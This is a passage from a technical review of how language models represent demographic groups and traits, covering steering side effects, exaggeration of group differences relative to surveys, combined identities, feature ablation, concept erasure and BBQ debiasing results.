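Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so it cannot predict such a pair. Even across all pairs, it explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in the effects, and the best of several refined versions explained 23 per cent. *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reaches a similar conclusion. Making trait vectors exactly perpendicular removed the overlap between them but hardly changed the models' behaviour. The Big Five vectors were nearly perpendicular to begin with, so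 the test is more informative for the looser collection of traits in the same study.

### Forecasting a side effect

Ong and colleagues also tried to predict side effects without steering. They recorded a model's activations on 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers at two layers, the one where they would add the vector and another four or five layers later. From these they fitted a matrix *W* that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. They also trained a probe *r*<sub>*j*</sub> at the later layer for each behaviour. To forecast what vector *v*<sub>*i*</sub> will do to behaviour *j*, one sends the vector through *W* and measures how far the result extends along the probe:

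$$\hat M_{ij} = \langle W v_i,\ r_j\rangle$$

The earlier example of age and caution shows why this can work where the cosine fails. Write each activation as two numbers, with the group first and the trait second. The later layer adds 0.3 units of caution for each unit of "older person" and leaves the group alone, so

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.3 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The pure group vector is (1, 0) and the probe for caution is (0, 1), so their cosine is 0. But *W* turns the group vector into (1, 0.3), which gives the correct forecast effect on caution, 0.3. *W* leaves the caution vector (0, 1) unchanged, so its forecast effect on the group is 0. The method can therefore represent a one-way link from group to trait.

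The forecasts were only moderately accurate. Their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for the cosine. Noise in the measurements limited the achievable correlation to about 0.8 to 0.9. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, whereas always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58 per cent of the time. The cosine got the sign right 66 to 75 per cent of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. However, the cosine works only for behaviours that have a reliable steering vector. The best predictor of an effect's size was how easily the behaviour changes in general.

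These forecasts could help a developer decide what to test first, but they can't replace testing. The scores also need caution. Two language models agreed closely on them, but when one of the researchers rated 15 of the main behaviours by hand, the researcher's rankings matched the models' well enough on only four.

### What a matrix of groups and traits would add

The 67 behaviours are ways an assistant does its work. None is a demographic group, and few are character traits in the sense used here. The matrix therefore shows that side effects of steering are common and often one-sided, but it does not show that steering toward women makes a model warmer or that steering toward older people makes it more cautious.

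The same method would work for groups. At 1,920 answers per vector (96 prompts, five strengths, four samples), testing 20 groups and 30 traits would take 96,000 answers per model, fewer than the roughly 128,000 that Ong and colleagues generated. Steering with each vector in turn would show which traits follow from each group and which groups follow from each trait. The group vectors would have to come from plain statements of identity, not from descriptions like that of Alex. Building each group vector again from different texts would show how much the results depend on the wording.

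Each group would again need a counterpart. In the existing matrix, the behaviour being measured explains 34 to 49 per cent of the variation in effect size, while the behaviour being steered explains only 5 to 15 per cent. Some traits may therefore change whenever the model is steered, whatever the direction. It would also help to control for how expansive the answers are, because a group vector that makes a model's answers longer could raise its scores for warmth and initiative without any stereotype about the group.

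One could then compare the differences between each group and its counterpart to stereotype ratings and surveys of real people. A match with the ratings but not the surveys would support the inheritance view, and a match with the surveys would support the population view.

### Trait vectors that change with the persona

A trait's direction may also vary between groups. Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model answers as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) extracts them again while the model plays various personas, and finds that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the persona. Larger differences in direction come with larger differences in steering effects and probe accuracy.

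Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the direction for caution is (1, 0) for the assistant and (0.6, 0.8) for an "older person" persona. The cosine between them is 0.6. If the persona becomes 10 units more cautious along its own direction, the activation moves by (6, 8), and a probe made for the assistant detects only 6 units. Steering weakens in the same way. Adding 10 units of the assistant's caution moves the persona only 6 units along its own caution direction. It also moves the persona 8 units at right angles to that direction, which changes something other than caution.

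If demographic personas shift trait directions like this, a probe could show a difference between groups that doesn't exist. Two personas might become equally cautious, but the one whose caution direction is closer to the assistant's would get the higher reading. The probe could also miss a real difference if it is less sensitive for one group. Researchers who compare groups should therefore extract the trait vector again under each persona, or at least check that the probe is equally accurate for all of them. They can also check the results independently by scoring the model's written answers, which doesn't rely on any direction in the activations.

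## Are the traits accurate or exaggerated?

When a group label changes a model's answers, the model may have learned something true about the group. Rich people worry less about their bills, so a model answering as a rich person should report less worry. Researchers distinguish accurate differences from stereotypes by comparing the shift a label causes in the model's answers with the real difference between the group and the population. Most of this work studies opinions rather than traits such as warmth or caution, because large surveys have recorded the opinions of many groups.

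### How to measure exaggeration

The comparison comes down to a ratio:

$$\text{exaggeration} = \frac{\text{shift in the model}}{\text{real difference}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the model's difference between groups matches the real one. A ratio of 2 means the model doubles the real difference, and a ratio of 0 means the label has no effect. The ratio is negative if the model's difference is in the wrong direction. When the real difference is close to zero, the ratio means little, and it is better to report the two differences separately.

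Survey answers are spread over several options, so researchers need a way to measure the distance between two sets of answers. The *total variation distance* is the share of people in one set who would have to change their answer to match the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, give an example from a survey that asked Americans how much they worry about paying their bills:

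| | A lot | A little | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 34% | 40% | 26% |
| Earning $100,000 or more | 12% | 43% | 45% |

The differences are 22, 3 and 19 points. Half their sum is 22, so 22 per cent of the high earners would have to change their answer to match the other group. When GPT-4o-mini simulated both groups, this distance was 55 per cent, 2.5 times as large. On a question about job worries, the real distance between Hispanic respondents and the population was 23 per cent, but the simulated distance was 0 because the model gave Hispanic people the same answers as the average American.

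Unlike total variation, the *earth mover's distance*, which Robbani used, takes into account how far apart the options are. It measures how far one group's ratings would have to move along the scale to match another's. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) shows why comparing averages is not enough. Four men and four women rated how offensive an online comment was, from 1 to 5. Two men chose 2 and two chose 3. Two women chose 1, one chose 3 and one chose 5. Both groups averaged 2.5, but the women's ratings would have to move by an average of one step to match the men's.

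Another measure is the share of variation in the answers that group membership explains. Two moderate errors can together make a weak link look strong on this measure. In the earlier example, two groups averaged 4 and 6 with a variance of 9 within each, and membership explained 10 per cent of the variation. Suppose a model doubles the gap, so that the variance between groups rises from 1 to 4. The share becomes 4/13, or 31 per cent. If the model also halves the standard deviation within each group, the variance within each falls to 2.25, and the share becomes 4/6.25, or 64 per cent.

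### Early evidence of caricature

In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) were among the first to compare portrayals written by models with those written by people. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself". They then compared the Black and white personas with texts that Black and white Americans had written from similar prompts. The models used more words from published lists of racial stereotypes than the people did.

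The models used only the favourable or neutral words on the stereotype lists, such as "tall" and "athletic", and never "lazy" or "violent". The human texts contained a wider range of words. Cheng and colleagues also used a method without lists to find words that set each group apart. GPT-4 gave Black women "strength" and "resilience" and described Asian women as "petite" and "delicate". The researchers argue that such praise still reduces people to a type. The word lists are a crude measure, since GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did.

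One explanation for such exaggeration comes from psychology. People tend to judge a group by what distinguishes it, even if the distinguishing feature is rare. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, give the example of red hair, which about 10 per cent of people of Irish descent have, compared with less than 2 per cent of people worldwide. The trait is at least five times as common in the group, so people overestimate it, although nine in ten people of Irish descent don't have it. The belief has a "kernel of truth", which a standard formula inflates by a factor *γ*:

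$$\text{believed average} = \text{real average} + \gamma\,(\text{real average} - \text{other group's average})$$

If Republicans average 5 on a seven-point political scale, Democrats average 3 and *γ* is 0.5, the believed averages are 6 and 2, which doubles the gap from 2 to 4.

Jeoung and colleagues asked several models, including GPT-4, where the two American parties stand on issues such as health insurance. The models' answers were more extreme than party supporters' own stated positions. That comparison is not quite fair, because a party's programme can be more extreme than its average supporter. But the models' answers were also more exaggerated than those of people who answered the same question about the parties.

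Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether a group label can override a view stated in the prompt. They had seven models write statements as people such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. Such people are common in survey data, where 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side. The models sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion even though the prompt asked for the opposite. When the assigned view was typical of a political group, 92.5 per cent of the statements supported it, compared with 75.9 per cent when it was not. The drop was smaller for race and gender, and averaged 9.7 points across politics, race and gender.

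### Which differences do models exaggerate?

In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen and colleagues gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked how each person would answer. The profiles for the American survey included age, sex, race, education, region, party and political views. One question asked whether it is better for everyone if the man works and the woman takes care of the home. Political views explained about 10 per cent of the variation in people's answers and 60 to 69 per cent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, political views explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation among people and up to 67 per cent in the models.

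These are extreme cases. Excluding runs with many unreadable answers, the median increase across all the combinations of question and group that the researchers analysed was 3 to 14 percentage points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. The American figures come from only three questions, because this measure only works for answers with a natural order. A different measure covering all ten questions also showed exaggeration, though for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the increase was statistically clear in only 22 of 40 combinations.

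The prompt may cause part of the exaggeration, because it asked for the single answer that a specific person would give. If 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another agree with a statement, the best guess is "agree" for everyone in the first group and "disagree" for everyone in the second. Even a model with accurate percentages would turn a gap of 10 points into one of 100. Chen and colleagues also asked for a probability for each option, which should avoid this problem, but the models still exaggerated, so the single-answer format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

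Models also sometimes rank groups in the wrong order, which exaggeration of real differences would not explain. When Chen and colleagues looked for the group most inclined towards one end of a scale, Sonnet 4.6 chose the wrong group in half of the American comparisons and 72 per cent of the international ones. On whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, real answers differed by less than 5 points between levels of education, while the model's differed by 74. Larger models were no more accurate in this respect than smaller ones, and often exaggerated more.

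Rennard and Xypolopoulos used a prompt that avoids the problem of the single best guess. It asked the model to distribute 1,000 imaginary members of a group over the possible answers. They compared the results with 15 rounds of a large American survey by the Pew Research Center. The table gives the average total variation distance between each group and the population, as a percentage:

| Identity | Real people | GPT-4o-mini | Ratio |
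|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.9 | 7.4 | 1.9 |
| Party | 7.1 | 13.0 | 1.8 |
| Race | 8.0 | 8.0 | 1.0 |
| Religion | 8.8 | 9.3 | 1.1 |

GPT-4o-mini nearly doubled the effects of gender and party, but hardly exaggerated those of race and religion, which divide real opinion more. Even when the ratio of the model's effect to the real one is near 1, the model can be wrong about individual racial or religious groups. It can overstate one group's difference and erase another's, as it did for Hispanic people on job worries, and still look right on average. The ratio also measures only the size of a shift, so the model's answers can move by the right amount in the wrong direction.

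Some of the apparent doubling may also be random noise. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos repeated one round of the survey, GPT-4o-mini's answers to identical prompts differed by about 12 per cent on average, more than most of the shifts in the table. But noise should inflate the figures in all four rows, so it would not explain why the model exaggerates gender and party more than race and religion.

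The best evidence of accuracy comes from workplace psychology. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, had 37 models fill in questionnaires about engagement, performance and attitudes to change at work, using the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees. They then changed one detail of each profile and repeated the questionnaires. Switching between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a difference of 0.46 among the real employees. Switching education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44, though the human figure depends on only 15 people with secondary education. Switching gender moved them by 0.06, and the human sample showed no clear gender difference.

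The match for managers is an average across models whose shifts ranged from 0.18 to 0.98. It may also be less exact than it looks, because real managers differ from other employees in age and education as well as rank, whereas the experiment changed only the rank. If those other differences explain part of the real gap, an accurate model should have shifted by less than 0.46. Even so, these shifts are not nearly as exaggerated as those Chen and colleagues found for politics. The reason may be that people in the training text argue much more about political identity than about the attitudes of middle managers, but nobody has tested this.

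These results also differ from Robbani's, in which changing the identity barely affected Mistral-7B's answers. The ratio therefore needs to be measured separately for each model, topic and prompt.

### Combined identities

Simulated respondents are most attractive for studying people whose combination of identities is rare in surveys. A typical round of a major American survey includes only about thirty Black Republicans. To simulate them accurately, a model has to take into account both their race and their party.

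Suppose 50 per cent of the population supports a policy, but 65 per cent of Black people and 30 per cent of Republicans do. If the effects of race and party are additive, support among Black Republicans is 50 + 15 − 20 = 45 per cent. A model that uses only party will predict 30 per cent, and one that uses only race will predict 65.

In real opinions, a combined group's difference from the population is close to the sum of the differences for its two identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos expressed it as a weighted sum of those two differences, and the median weights were both 0.95, where weights of 1 would be exact addition.

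The researchers used the models' errors to test whether a model given two identities uses both. Each identity on its own produces a characteristic error, such as too many people who worry a lot. A model that uses both identities should make both errors together, while a model that drops one should make only the error of the other. Across eight models, the error with both identities was closer to the error of a single identity than to the sum of the two in 75 to 81 per cent of cases. This test somewhat favours the single identity, because the researchers picked whichever of the two fitted better. In artificial data that always contained both errors, a single error still fitted better than the sum 40 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent when the data contained only one error. GPT-4o-mini's 78 per cent is close to what one would see if it used only one identity.

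Newer models did no better, with 79 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 78 for Claude Sonnet 5. Telling GPT-4o-mini to take both identities into account made no difference. With three identities, the full sum gave the best match in only 8 to 10 per cent of cases.

When a prompt combined identities, which one influenced the models' answers depended little on which mattered more to real opinions. The models ignored race and religion too often and used gender too often. GPT-4o-mini mainly ignored the labels Black, Hispanic, Asian, Jewish and atheist, and it used "White" more often than the survey data justified. A racial label that has a realistic effect by itself may therefore have almost none once the prompt adds another identity.

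Survey data gives better estimates than a model for small groups defined by several identities. When the researchers added up the real survey differences for each identity, the average error was 6 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GPT-4o-mini's simulation. Adding up the model's own answers for each identity gave an error of 25 per cent. Most of the error is therefore already present when the model simulates one identity at a time, and teaching it to combine identities would not fix that.

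### The role of later training

Occhipinti and colleagues compared 11 *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions further trained to follow instructions. The models rated how offensive, polite or intimate real texts were, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. The researchers measured how close each model's ratings were to those of people from the demographic group, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

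Averaged over the base models, a profile brought the ratings closer to those of the group it named, and this held for every group. In instruction-tuned models, a profile improved the match for white people and men but worsened it for women, Asian people and Black people. The match fell most for Black women on offensiveness, by 0.087, which put the ratings about a third of a step further from those of real Black women on the five-point scale.

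The improvement in base models does not prove that they understand the groups better. Without a profile, they rated the comments as too offensive, and most profiles lowered their ratings, which helped whichever group the profile named. In the tuned models, many profiles raised the ratings and moved them away from people's. To remove such general shifts, one can compare each group with its counterpart. The figures below do this by subtracting the published averages for one group from those for the other, on a scale from 0 to 100:

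| Gap in average ratings | Real people | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus white, offensiveness | 7.0 | 7.5 | 10.6 |
| Black minus white, intimacy | 4.3 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| Black minus white, politeness | 2.9 | −3.2 | −4.8 |
| Women minus men, offensiveness | −0.3 | 1.8 | 4.3 |
| Women minus men, intimacy | 2.9 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Women minus men, politeness | −0.4 | 0.2 | −1.1 |

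In every row, the gap is larger in the tuned models than in the base models, whatever its direction. The tuned models are less accurate than the base models on offensiveness. The base models had the gap between Black and white people about right, while the tuned models exaggerate it by half and also show a gap between women and men that hardly exists among the people in the study. The tuned models are more accurate on intimacy, where the base models understated both gaps. The real gaps are uncertain, since only 251 people rated the offensive comments.

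Later training therefore seems to strengthen the effect of a group label without making it more accurate. This may be because tuned models put most of their probability on one or two answers, so a small influence from the label can move a rating by a whole step. Liu and colleagues similarly found that models with more training on human feedback followed personas more reliably but expressed a smaller range of views for each.

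Further training can't explain why models drop race and religion from combined identities. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found this tendency in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, and further training barely changed it. A smaller test on Mistral-7B gave the same result. In these two models, the tendency must come from the original training. The uneven effects in Occhipinti and colleagues' experiment appear only after tuning, so correcting one problem will not necessarily correct the other.

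### Should a simulation keep the real differences?

As Anthis and colleagues argued, removing true differences makes a simulation less accurate. A model in which Hispanic respondents worry as much as everyone else about losing their jobs would mislead a city that is planning support for people with that fear. Rennard and Xypolopoulos therefore recommend adjusting models to match measured differences. They warn against simply making models respond more strongly to race, because without real data to match, this would produce caricatures.

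The main objection is that an accurate average still misdescribes many individuals. In the earlier example, two groups average 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of 3 in each. If the answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the lower group will give a higher answer than a random member of the higher group about 32 per cent of the time. In real data, too, demographics are a weak guide to a person's answers. Chen and colleagues built a table that predicts each person's answer by using the most common answer among people with similar demographics. It was right 59 per cent of the time on the American questions and 39 per cent on the international ones. None of the four language models was more accurate than the table, and all of them were less accurate on the international questions.

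A simulation should therefore reproduce the disagreement within each group as well as the gap between groups, but models often fail at this. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes work by Peng and colleagues on "digital twins", models that stand in for particular people. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of 164 measures. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites several other studies that found the same problem, and one in which simulated answers were closer to what outsiders expect of a group than to what its members say. Models can also make the opposite error. When Rennard and Xypolopoulos had models distribute 1,000 people over the options, the answers were more spread out than in the real survey. Correcting the average answer won't correct the spread, so anyone who simulates a group should check both against real data.

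The objection is stronger when a model deals with one person. A survey average is a reasonable guess about a stranger, but it should count for much less once that person has said what they think. If a liberal says they support military spending, a model that describes them as opposing it is wrong, even if most liberals do oppose it.

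## Can a model recognise a group without stereotyping it?

Shan and Mueller tested whether a developer can remove a stereotype from a model without removing the group concept. They ablated parts of the model and measured which abilities it lost.

### Removing features from Gemma

Gemma-2-9B was given lists of eight words and told to write a race or a gender after each one. Some lists tested recognition with first names, from a set of 400 with a known race and gender. Others tested stereotyping with professions, such as nurse, engineer and CEO. Before any ablation, the model gave the expected race for 94.9 per cent of the names and the expected gender for 87.3 per cent.

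The bias score for a profession measures how far the model's answers *P* are from an even split *R*:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\|R) = \sum_{c} P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

The published figures are consistent with base-2 logarithms. A profession then scores 0 if the model labels it male four times out of eight, 0.46 if seven times, and 1 if all eight. With four races instead of two genders, the maximum score is 2.

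The researchers split the activations into sparse autoencoder features and chose up to 100 per layer to ablate. One set contained the features with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer. Another contained those whose activity correlated most strongly with a group label. These sets can differ because a feature can track race closely without affecting the answer. A third set contained only the features found in both. The researchers chose the features using either the name lists or the profession lists, then tested the ablated model on both.

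| Ablated features | Correct names | Bias about professions |
|---|---|---|
| **Race:** none | 94.9% | 0.910 |
| Largest effect, name lists | 92.9% | 0.599 |
| Highest correlation, name lists | 95.2% | 1.125 |
| Both methods, name lists | 95.1% | 1.784 |
| Largest effect, profession lists | 94.3% | 0.700 |
| Highest correlation, profession lists | 81.1% | 1.011 |
| **Gender:** none | 87.3% | 0.686 |
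| Largest effect, name lists | 88.0% | 0.644 |

Ablating the features with the largest effect on the name lists reduced race bias by 34.2 per cent and made name recognition only 2.1 per cent less accurate. The same method reduced gender bias by 6.1 per cent and improved name recognition by 0.8 per cent. But ablating the features that both methods had picked raised race bias by 96 per cent, to near its maximum. Ablating the features that correlated with race on the profession lists raised race bias by 11 per cent and made name recognition 14.5 per cent less accurate.

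In another task, the model wrote down the level of education that goes with each profession. Some differences between professions are justified, so the researchers compared the answers with American labour statistics instead of an even split. The method that had worked for race and gender raised the bias by 75.5 per cent, because the ablated model answered "Bachelor" for nearly every profession. Before ablation, it gave counsellors a master's degree 75 per cent of the time; afterwards, it gave them a bachelor's degree 86 per cent of the time. Choosing features by correlation lowered the education bias by about 31 per cent, but raised race bias by 3 per cent. With those features ablated, the model also gave lawyers a doctorate only 43 per cent of the time, down from 100 per cent, although American lawyers normally need a doctoral-level law degree.

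### How separate are the two abilities?

Shan and Mueller conclude that stereotyping and recognition are "mechanistically independent", but they also call race bias "deeply entangled" with the recognition of race. These claims can't both be true of race in general. The evidence for gender is also weaker than the percentages make it seem.

The gender score is an average over 41 professions, and it fell by 0.042, or about 1.72 summed across all of them. Nearly all of that came from cook, which fell by 0.59, and CEO and supervisor, which fell by 0.54 each. The model judged each profession only eight times, and a profession's score drops by 0.54 when the model names the same gender seven times instead of eight. The whole 6.1 per cent therefore seems to come from about three changed answers out of 328.

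A second test, WinoGender, gives better evidence for gender. It has 720 sentences in which the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, and in 240 of them the pronoun conflicts with the majority gender of the occupation. Ablating the features with the largest effect raised accuracy on these 240 from 69.6 to 79.6 per cent. Accuracy on the other 480, calculated from the published averages, stayed at about 82 or 83 per cent. The model relied less on the stereotype and could still resolve the pronouns. All the ways of choosing features worked about equally well here, so the choice matters less than it did for race.

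The drop in race bias is much larger, but it depends on the answer format and the model. When the model had to write the label before the word ("Asian – Ming"), every ablation of race features made name recognition less accurate and increased the bias. In the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the method cut gender bias by about 24 per cent but race bias by no more than 4 per cent. However, that model recognised the race of only 62 per cent of the names, so there was less recognition to preserve.

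Even the best result for race doesn't prove two mechanisms exist. Suppose a single feature adds 2 units of evidence for "Asian" to both "Ming" and "engineer", bringing their totals to 6 and 1, and the model answers "Asian" whenever the total is above zero. Ablating the feature lowers the totals to 4 and −1, so only the answer for "engineer" changes. The feature seems to affect only the stereotype, although it contributed equally to both. The experiment recorded the model's top answer, so it would miss the loss of confidence for "Ming". Comparing probabilities before and after ablation would reveal it. Finding a second set of features whose removal damages recognition but not the stereotype would be stronger evidence for two mechanisms.

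The ablated features are also hard to interpret. The most influential ones respond to dates, technical terms and computer code, not to race or gender. Shan and Mueller suggest that the model treats formal language as a sign of competence and links competence to particular groups. But the prompts were neatly formatted lists, so the features might just help the model handle lists. On average, ablating the features with the largest effect raised the perplexity of the answers by 30 per cent, which suggests some general disruption. For the best race result the rise was only 3.4 per cent, so disruption is a less likely explanation for that result. Ablating a set of random features would have tested this explanation directly, but the study did not include one.

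The results support ablation as a remedy for a specific bias in a specific task. Developers who apply it need to test recognition and stereotyping again in the format their product uses.

### Why perpendicular vectors still interfere

Another approach is to subtract the part of a group vector that points along a trait vector, which leaves the two perpendicular. Researchers have mostly tried this with pairs of personality traits, but the geometry is the same for a group and a trait.

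In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) made vectors for the Big Five personality traits in Llama-3-8B and Ministral-8B and compared several ways of removing the overlap between them. The strictest method turns all five vectors at once, each as little as possible, until every pair is perpendicular. For example, if two vectors are 60 degrees apart, it turns each outward by 15 degrees.

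GPT-4o-mini then rated the steered texts for all five traits on a scale from 1 to 5. In Llama, texts steered towards openness scored 3.1 points higher on openness than texts steered away from it, but 3.5 points lower on neuroticism, so the side effect was larger than the intended effect. With perpendicular vectors, they scored 2.9 points higher on openness and 3.0 points lower on neuroticism. Averaged over all five traits in both models, using perpendicular vectors reduced the largest side effect only from 2.85 to 2.55 points.

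The texts also became less fluent, with the fluency rating falling from 5.0 to 4.4 for texts steered towards openness and from 3.8 to 2.8 for texts steered away from it. Clumsy writing may make a speaker seem less open, less organised and more anxious all at once, so some of the interference could come from the rating. But *Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* also found that perpendicular vectors hardly changed behaviour, so the problem is not confined to one set of vectors.

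The earlier example of age and caution shows how this can happen. The group direction *g* and the caution direction *t* were perpendicular from the start, but a later layer still added 0.3 units of caution for each unit of "older person".

To keep caution constant in this model, one would have to steer with a vector that is *not* perpendicular to it:

$$v = g - 0.3\,t$$

At strength 2, this vector raises *G* by 2 and lowers *T* by 0.6. The later layer then adds the 0.6 back:

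$$T_{\text{new}} = (T - 0.6) + 0.3\,(G + 2) = T + 0.3\,G$$

The result is the same as without steering, even though the cosine between *v* and the caution direction is about −0.29. A researcher who wants to change a group without changing a trait should therefore aim for zero effect on behaviour rather than a cosine of zero. But someone has to measure the value 0.3 first.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) takes a step in this direction. It trains the vectors for the Big Five one after another, each on activations already shifted by the earlier vectors, so that each new vector accounts for the effects of the earlier ones. The paper reports independent control of several traits at once. Part of its evidence is that the vectors end up nearly perpendicular, but given Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, this is weak support by itself. The method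 still needs testing on larger models.

### Erasing the group

A more drastic remedy is *concept erasure*, which edits a model's activations so that no probe can detect a person's group, while keeping as much other information as possible. This gives up on recognising the group, so it suits only tasks in which the group should never matter.

The simplest methods for removing group information are linear. They find the direction that separates the groups and subtract each activation's projection onto it, often repeating this until a linear probe does no better than chance. But information about the group can survive in combinations of an activation's numbers. Suppose each activation has two numbers, which are equally often (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for women and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for men. Both groups average (0, 0), so there is no difference in means to remove, and neither number reveals the gender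 by itself. However, the product of the two numbers is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so they could in principle use such a combination.

Shan and Mueller cite Gonen and Goldberg (2019), who argued that debiasing methods for word embeddings cover up gender bias without removing it. After the he–she direction is removed, "nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he". But it may still be close to "receptionist" and far from "engineer", because the embeddings still contain other associations learned from gendered text. A test that measures bias only along the removed direction will miss these associations.

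Erasing a concept more thoroughly tends to damage other information. Imagine a set of biographies, half of nurses and half of engineers, in which 90 per cent of the nurses and 10 per cent of the engineers are women. If the edited activations still show who is a nurse, a probe can predict gender correctly 90 per cent of the time from profession alone. To bring that down to 50 per cent, the method must also alter the information about profession. Likewise, if older people in the training text are more cautious, removing every clue to age also removes some information about caution.

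Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, state the trade-off precisely. Let *X* be the original activation, *C* the group and *Z* the edited activation. If *Z* reveals nothing about *C*, then the information that *Z* keeps about *X* is

$$I(X;Z) = H(X \mid C) - H(X \mid Z, C)$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the activation given only the group, and no method can change it. The second is the uncertainty that remains given both the edited activation and the group. To preserve as much as possible, a method should therefore let us rebuild the original activation from *Z* and *C* together.

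Their method trains two networks to do this. An encoder turns *X* into *Z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *X* from *Z* and the group label. Training penalises the encoder whenever *Z* is statistically related to the group. If the decoder rebuilds *X* perfectly and *Z* is unrelated to the group, *Z* keeps everything except the group. This guarantee assumes that the group is independent of everything else in the activation, which is false in the example of the nurses. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that perfect erasure and perfect preservation are incompatible without this independence, but in a simulation, small departures from it did only a little damage.

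The decoder can also change the group. Given the edited activation of a woman's biography and the label "man", it produces an activation for a similar biography of a man. This could steer towards a group more cleanly than a difference in means, because the rest of the activation should stay the same. However, the later layers could still infer traits from the new group.

In *MANCE*, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026) try another way to limit the damage. They assume that natural activations occupy only a small part of the available space, and that edits do more harm when they move activations outside it. They train a probe for the concept and compute the change to an activation that would most impair the probe's predictions. They then keep only the part of that change that lies along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. They apply the edits in small steps and retrain the probe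 from time to time, because a new probe may detect information that the old one missed.

Avitan and colleagues tested the method in 119 settings with text and images, including 13 language models. They measured *leakage* (how well a new probe can still recover the concept) and *surgicality* (how well probes can still recover other concepts). Adding their step to earlier methods reduced leakage and did little harm to the other concepts. The tests relied on probes, so they don't show how the method affects the model's answers.

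### When a model notices race less

Erasing a model's concept of a group could also make bias worse if the model's safeguards depend on recognising that group. Sun and colleagues found signs of this in Llama 3. Training against open racism increased the model's stereotyped matches in the word-matching test described earlier, apparently because the model treated "black" as a colour.

To check how the model interpreted the word, they copied its activation into the question "What does [MASK] refer to?", with "race" and "color" as the options. Activations from the original model moved the answer about equally towards both options. Those from the trained model favoured colour, unless the prompt had used names such as DeShawn, when they favoured race. The trained model could still represent race but did not when the context was ambiguous.

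They then made an 8-billion-parameter version represent race. In the first experiment, they took the activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white" and inserted them into the matching task. The share of stereotyped matches fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent, where 50 per cent would be chance. For weapons it fell from 90 to 57.5 per cent. The insertion worked best in the early layers and had little or no effect after layer 18, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself to reduce stereotyping.

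In the second experiment, the researchers trained the model on 431 examples that treated the two words as races. Stereotyped matches fell to 42.4 per cent. When they retrained only the early layers, the model's agreement with openly biased statements also fell, from 61.1 to 11.5 per cent. Training may have had the larger effect partly because some example answers described discrimination at work, so the model may have learned to expect a discussion of unfairness as well as to read "black" as a race.

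These experiments support the separability view in one respect, because the model stereotyped less when it represented the group more clearly. They also count against the assumption that less information about a group always means less bias. But the evidence comes from two ambiguous words in one family of models. A word like "woman" has no second meaning for the model to use instead, so representing the group more clearly might strengthen the stereotype.

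Some of the retrained models also gave clear answers less often. When the researchers retrained all the layers or only the late ones, about 17 per cent of responses gave no clear answer, even when the question contained enough information, compared with 0.7 per cent before retraining. When they retrained only the early layers, the figure was 3.7 per cent. A model that doesn't answer can't give a stereotyped answer, so missing answers can make a debiasing method look better than it is.

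### Less bias or fewer answers?

The problem is especially serious for BBQ, a bias test in which every question has an option like "can't be determined". That option is correct for half of the questions. The rest include details that establish who did what, so the correct answer is a person.

Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Perspectives*, made eight vectors to counter biases about age, race, gender and other characteristics in Mistral 7B. Each vector came from 300 pairs of BBQ questions that differed only in whether the answer was more or less stereotyped. The vectors raised average accuracy on new BBQ questions from 52.1 to 65.0 per cent, compared with 61.1 per cent for an instruction to be fair and unbiased and 58.3 per cent for fine-tuning on the same data. The score on a standard test of general knowledge fell from 50.7 per cent to 46.8 per cent with the vectors,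 34.4 per cent with the instruction and 27.3 per cent after fine-tuning.

In the paper's example, the police stop a car containing David Li and Timothy Schneider, and the question is who was driving. The model answered "David Li" without steering and "Can't answer" with it. The second answer is better, but steering may have made the model less prejudiced or merely less likely to name anyone. The published accuracies combine both halves of the test, and the study did not compare the steering vectors with random ones.

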